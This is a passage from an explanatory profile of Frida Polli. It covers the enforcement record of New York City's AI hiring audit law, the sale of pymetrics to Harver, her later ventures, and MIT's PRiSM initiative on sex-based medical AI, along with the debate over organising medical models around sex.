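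Criticism continued after the vote. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told O'Brien that the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard" that could give vendors a "fig leaf". She said that a late revision had reduced the bill to little more than what civil rights law already required, and that it did not cover discrimination based on age or disability. Stoyanovich liked the rules on telling applicants about the tools but thought the audit requirements were "very easy to meet".

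They were easy for pymetrics. O'Brien noted that the law favoured companies that already published fairness audits, and pymetrics had done so that March. HireVue welcomed the bill too, and few of the leading vendors opposed it.

Polli's defence was that the industry needed more openness. She told O'Brien that the technology was "incredibly positive" but could do a lot of harm without transparency, and Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* quotes her calling the law a potential "big moment" for responsible regulation. This fits her view of the four-fifths rule as a minimum, but it doesn't address her company's commercial advantage. MacCarthy, another of HR Brew's interviewees, argued more fully for starting with a simple test. He thought that working out what a good audit is might take a decade or two, and that the four-fifths rule was good enough in the meantime.

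That is a reasonable case for a weak law over no law, provided that employers obey it and the city enforces it.

### How the law has worked

Few employers have published audit reports or notices so far. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. As the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, the law covers only tools that play the predominant role in a decision, so employers can avoid it by giving that role to human managers. Polli had always told clients to weigh pymetrics scores alongside other information, and a client that did so could argue that it never needed an audit.

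*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

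*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives some of the state audit's figures. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. Only three of 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. The department received just two complaints in two years, but that may be a poor measure of how often employers broke the law. According to the comptroller's summary, republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, so they would have no reason to complain.

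Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department has since become more aggressive in general, which WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) credits to a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and to more money and staff. Local Law 144 does not seem to have changed in 2026, but state legislators have proposed bills that would cover tools that play a smaller role in hiring decisions and let applicants sue vendors.

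Federal policy may be moving away from this kind of testing. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate-impact rules contradicts Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. If federal agencies stop enforcing those rules, employers will have less reason to run the test that Polli promoted, except where a state or city requires it.

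## What has she done since selling the company?

Polli sold pymetrics in August 2022 to Harver, a larger company that sells hiring software, and worked there for a time. She has since started an AI ethics organisation and an investment venture. She has also returned to MIT, where she leads a project on sex differences in medicine.

### The sale to Harver

Harver (2022) announced on 11 August that it had completed its purchase of pymetrics. Harver had more than 1,300 customers and already sold behavioural, cognitive and personality tests, as well as software for reference checks. It said pymetrics would add a "behavioral-based AI methodology" and help it serve employers hiring for both professional and hourly jobs. Polli said the combined company could make decisions about staff fairer and more effective. At least one large employer, the brewer AB InBev, already used both companies' products.

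Harver did not disclose a price in the press release or its blog post about the purchase. Polli's Milken Institute biography calls the sale a "successful exit to private equity", but outsiders can't tell whether the investors made a profit. *Dr. Frida Polli*, a biography from Trilantic North America, an investment firm she advises, instead calls Harver a "strategic acquirer". That term usually means a company that buys another in the same business, which fits Harver better. Both descriptions could be accurate if private equity investors owned Harver.

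After the sale, Polli became Harver's chief data science officer, according to the Trilantic biography. It does not give the date she left, and no other reliable source seems to. She founded her next organisation in 2023, so she may have left that year, but she could have held both jobs for a while. MIT News and the Milken biography leave out the Harver job, which suggests it was brief.

Harver said in its blog post that the pymetrics staff would join its own and that the assessments would become part of its existing range. It promised that unbiased hiring would remain a priority but did not say whether it would commission more outside audits like the one by Northeastern University. Employers kept using the product after the sale. The data Bommasani and colleagues studied include applications scored up to December 2022, and a white paper on auditing appeared under the pymetrics name in 2023.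 It is unclear how many employers still use the games.

### Alethia AI and Rosalind Ventures

Polli founded Alethia AI in 2023. Its purpose is to promote transparency in technology, according to MIT News, or the ethical use of AI, according to her Milken and Trilantic biographies. Either would follow from her work on hiring audits. But Alethia seems to have no public record of a product, publication or client, so it is hard to say what it does. It could be a consultancy, an advocacy group or mainly a name under which Polli speaks and advises.

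She launched Rosalind Ventures in 2024 to invest in science and health care companies founded by women. None of her biographies names a company it has backed or gives the size of its fund, if it has one.

Polli has also served for several years on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils, which are groups of experts who advise the Forum. Her biographies do not name the councils. The Forum's profile of her is out of date. Its heading is "Founder, Alethia", but the text below still describes her as chief executive of pymetrics.

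Around the same time, she became involved in research on women's ageing at the Buck Institute, a research centre in California. The Trilantic biography lists her as entrepreneur in residence at a consortium there, and MIT News lists her as an adviser to the institute's Center for Healthy Aging in Women. The consortium, since renamed the Productive Health Consortium, has supported 57 research grants on four continents, according to the Buck Institute's *The Center for Healthy Aging in Women*.

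### The return to MIT

In December 2024 MIT announced that Polli would be the first visiting innovation scholar in its Schwarzman College of Computing, for the 2024–25 academic year. She still held the title in 2026, so the college seems to have extended the appointment.

Polli originally planned to work with Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT professor of economics and computer science, on how people and algorithms work together. They wanted to gather researchers from across MIT to work on specific problems, develop a branch of computer science devoted to behaviour, and train scientists in both fields. Polli told MIT News that people often get poor results from algorithms because most "are not built with human interplay in mind".

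Her former product is an example of what she meant. Recruiters with too many applicants to consider probably treated its "do not recommend" as a rejection, whatever pymetrics advised. Testing the model alone would miss this problem, because it arises from how busy recruiters use the result. A designer who started by considering how recruiters work might show the scores differently, or make sure someone reads a sample of the rejected applications.

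Mullainathan welcomed the appointment, saying that Polli had thrived in "academia, civil society, and the marketplace" and that MIT was "unreasonably lucky" to have her. Their plan to study people and algorithms does not seem to have led to any published results, and Polli's public work at MIT soon turned to medicine.

### From Female Medicine through Machine Learning to PRiSM

Polli's medical initiative began in 2025 as Female Medicine through Machine Learning. It is now called PRiSM, short for Precision, Sex-based Medicine. Precision medicine tailors prevention and treatment to the individual patient. The Milken biography says Polli founded and leads the initiative, while TIME's *Ovaries Could Unlock Secrets of Longevity* (2026) says she "helped launch" it. TIME still used the old name in January 2026, so the name probably changed later that year.

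The initiative's aims also changed. In 2025 it aimed to build open-source medical tools for "female bodies", according to *MIT Women's Health AI Hackathon*, MIT FMML's page about its first big event. MIT PRiSM now describes a more ambitious goal, a predictive model of human health that treats sex as its "primary organizing principle". The model would cover genes, molecules, cells, organs and the whole body, for use by researchers and doctors.

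To build it, the team would have to combine several kinds of data. One AI model might learn how genes affect cell activity, and another might learn from medical records how diseases develop. If researchers could join the two, they might be able to trace how a genetic difference affects cells and eventually a patient's health, and whether those effects differ between men and women. The initiative argues that recent advances in AI and the availability of large health datasets now make this plausible.

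Joining the levels is likely to be difficult, because few datasets contain detailed measurements of the same people's genes, cells, organs and long-term health. PRiSM expects "unique datasets" to help, but it does not name them. Some are proprietary, which may limit what it can share in its planned open-access resource.

The team list on the earlier MIT FMML website includes Mullainathan and several outside researchers. David Pepin, of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, studies a hormone that limits how many ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs develop, start to grow. Cecilia Lindgren co-directs AI and robotics at the Ellison Institute of Technology. Srikanth Nadhamuni, another visiting innovation scholar at MIT, was chief technology officer of Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system. The list also includes seven students from MIT, Harvard and the Albert Einstein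 College of Medicine.

### The missing data on women

Polli's case for the initiative starts with a lack of data. She told TIME that less than 10 per cent of the clinical and scientific data from the past century is estimated to come from "female physiology". The hackathon page gives a figure of about 5 per cent for medical research data. Neither figure comes with a source or a definition, and the share could vary a lot depending on whether it counts studies, patients or laboratory cells. The broader point doesn't depend on the exact number, since clinical trials in the United States did not have to include women until 1993, as TIME notes.

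The initiative's clearest research aim so far concerns how the ovaries age. They age faster than most other organs, and after menopause a woman's risk of heart disease, dementia and osteoporosis rises sharply. Doctors have no test that directly measures how far the ovaries have aged. Polli's team is using AI to search large health datasets for genetic and lifestyle factors that may drive this aging. She told TIME the goal is to find biomarkers (measurable signs in the body) that could predict when a woman will reach menopause.

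This would be useful even if the team never built its model of the whole body. A woman who knew she was likely to reach menopause early could plan when to have children or start treatment sooner. But a biomarker can predict menopause without causing it, so finding one would not necessarily show doctors how to delay it. Researchers would also need to test the biomarker on women whose data they had not used to find it.

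Other scientists are working on the same problem. Coleen Murphy at Princeton is developing a blood test, and Francesca Duncan at Northwestern is working on an ultrasound test based on ovarian stiffness, which increases with age. Polli's approach could complement theirs by suggesting what to measure, but only if existing datasets contain the right information.

### What the initiative has produced

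The initiative held its first hackathon, a one-day contest to build prototypes, on 17 May 2025. The prizes included money, $40,000 in credits for OpenAI's services, and advice from lawyers and investors. The event page lists 32 projects. The winner, MatriGuard, was designed to detect violence by a partner during and after pregnancy, using health records and a chatbot for patients. Second place went to an app that uses a phone camera to check for signs of a vein disease, and third to a tool that analyzes a woman's voice on everyday calls for signs of conditions including depression and menopause.

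Three of MatriGuard's five members are also on the initiative's team list, though it isn't clear whether they joined before or after the contest. The event probably helped bring people into the field, but a prototype built in one day is far from a tested medical product. A tool that misses partner violence, or wrongly flags it, could do real harm. Most of the projects were apps for a particular condition or need and have little to do with the model PRiSM now wants to build.

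Since then, the initiative has held or taken part in lunches, networking events and a breakfast in London. Its website links to the TIME article and an Oprah Daily feature, both from January 2026, and lists a Women's Health Research Symposium for November 2026. It lists no papers, datasets or working models. In autumn 2026, well over a year after the hackathon, the team still described itself as "just launching". That is not unusual for a project of this size, but PRiSM is so far a research plan with no findings to judge.

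### Should medical models sort people by sex?

Some researchers object to organising medical algorithms around sex. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) examined three examples from Alzheimer's research. They did not assess PRiSM, but their argument is relevant to any project that gives sex such a central role.

Ichikawa and colleagues describe three ways such models can mislead. A model can hide scientists' disagreement about how sex affects a disease, obscure social causes, or reinforce "male" and "female" as two fixed categories when people within each vary widely. The researchers argue that even if the designers only want to make predictions, readers are likely to conclude that biological sex causes the differences.

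An example with invented numbers illustrates the second problem. Suppose 30 per cent of people who leave school early develop a disease, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, regardless of sex. If 60 per cent of the women in a dataset left school early but only 20 per cent of the men did, then 22 per cent of the women and 14 per cent of the men will get the disease. A model given only a person's sex will estimate every woman's risk at 22 per cent, including women who finished school, whose real risk is 10 per cent. It will also underestimate the risk for men who left early. A doctor who saw these results might look for a hormonal explanation for a difference that came from schooling.

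Medical algorithms often use a patient's sex as an input. In *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties*, Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao (2026) reviewed 602 tools in MDCalc, an online collection of medical calculators. They note that tools with sex or gender inputs typically don't specify which aspect is supposed to matter. If the relevant factor is body weight or a hormone level, measuring it directly would often be better.

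The case for paying attention to sex is also strong. Tufts Medicine's *Research Spotlight* (2026) summarises a paper by Chloe Bird and Hamad Al Ibrahim, who argue that much of the evidence behind precision medicine does not adequately reflect women's health. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Sheng, Aurand and Hook-Barnard, 2025) makes a similar point about diseases, drugs and medical devices, and calls for Congress to fund more research on sex differences.

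UC San Diego's *Recognizing sex differences in disease can improve treatments for all* also offers some experimental support. It reports a study of aortic valve stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, in which drugs worked differently depending on how the disease progresses in males and females. The researchers used an AI-based system to adjust the treatment to differences between male and female cells. This is close to the link between cells and treatment that PRiSM hopes to make, although a difference in cells does not prove that patients would do better on sex-specific drugs.

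Ignoring sex can also hide a model's failures. If 90 per cent of the patients in a test are men, and a model is right about 95 per cent of the men but only 70 per cent of the women, its overall accuracy is 92.5 per cent. Nobody would notice the problem without checking women separately. Polli's company checked its hiring models this way, though they never used sex as an input. Medical researchers can do the same, so the need to test for sex differences doesn't by itself justify building a model around those differences.

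The objection's relevance to PRiSM depends on what the team builds. It has little force against the research on ovarian ageing, which compares women with other women. It would matter more for a disease such as Alzheimer's, which affects both sexes and has social as well as biological causes. A model that includes genes, hormones and cells might explain why men and women differ, which would be better than using sex as a stand-in for all three. But PRiSM's stated plan runs from genes to the whole body and does not mention education, income or access to care. Without data on these, the model could misattribute their effects to biology.
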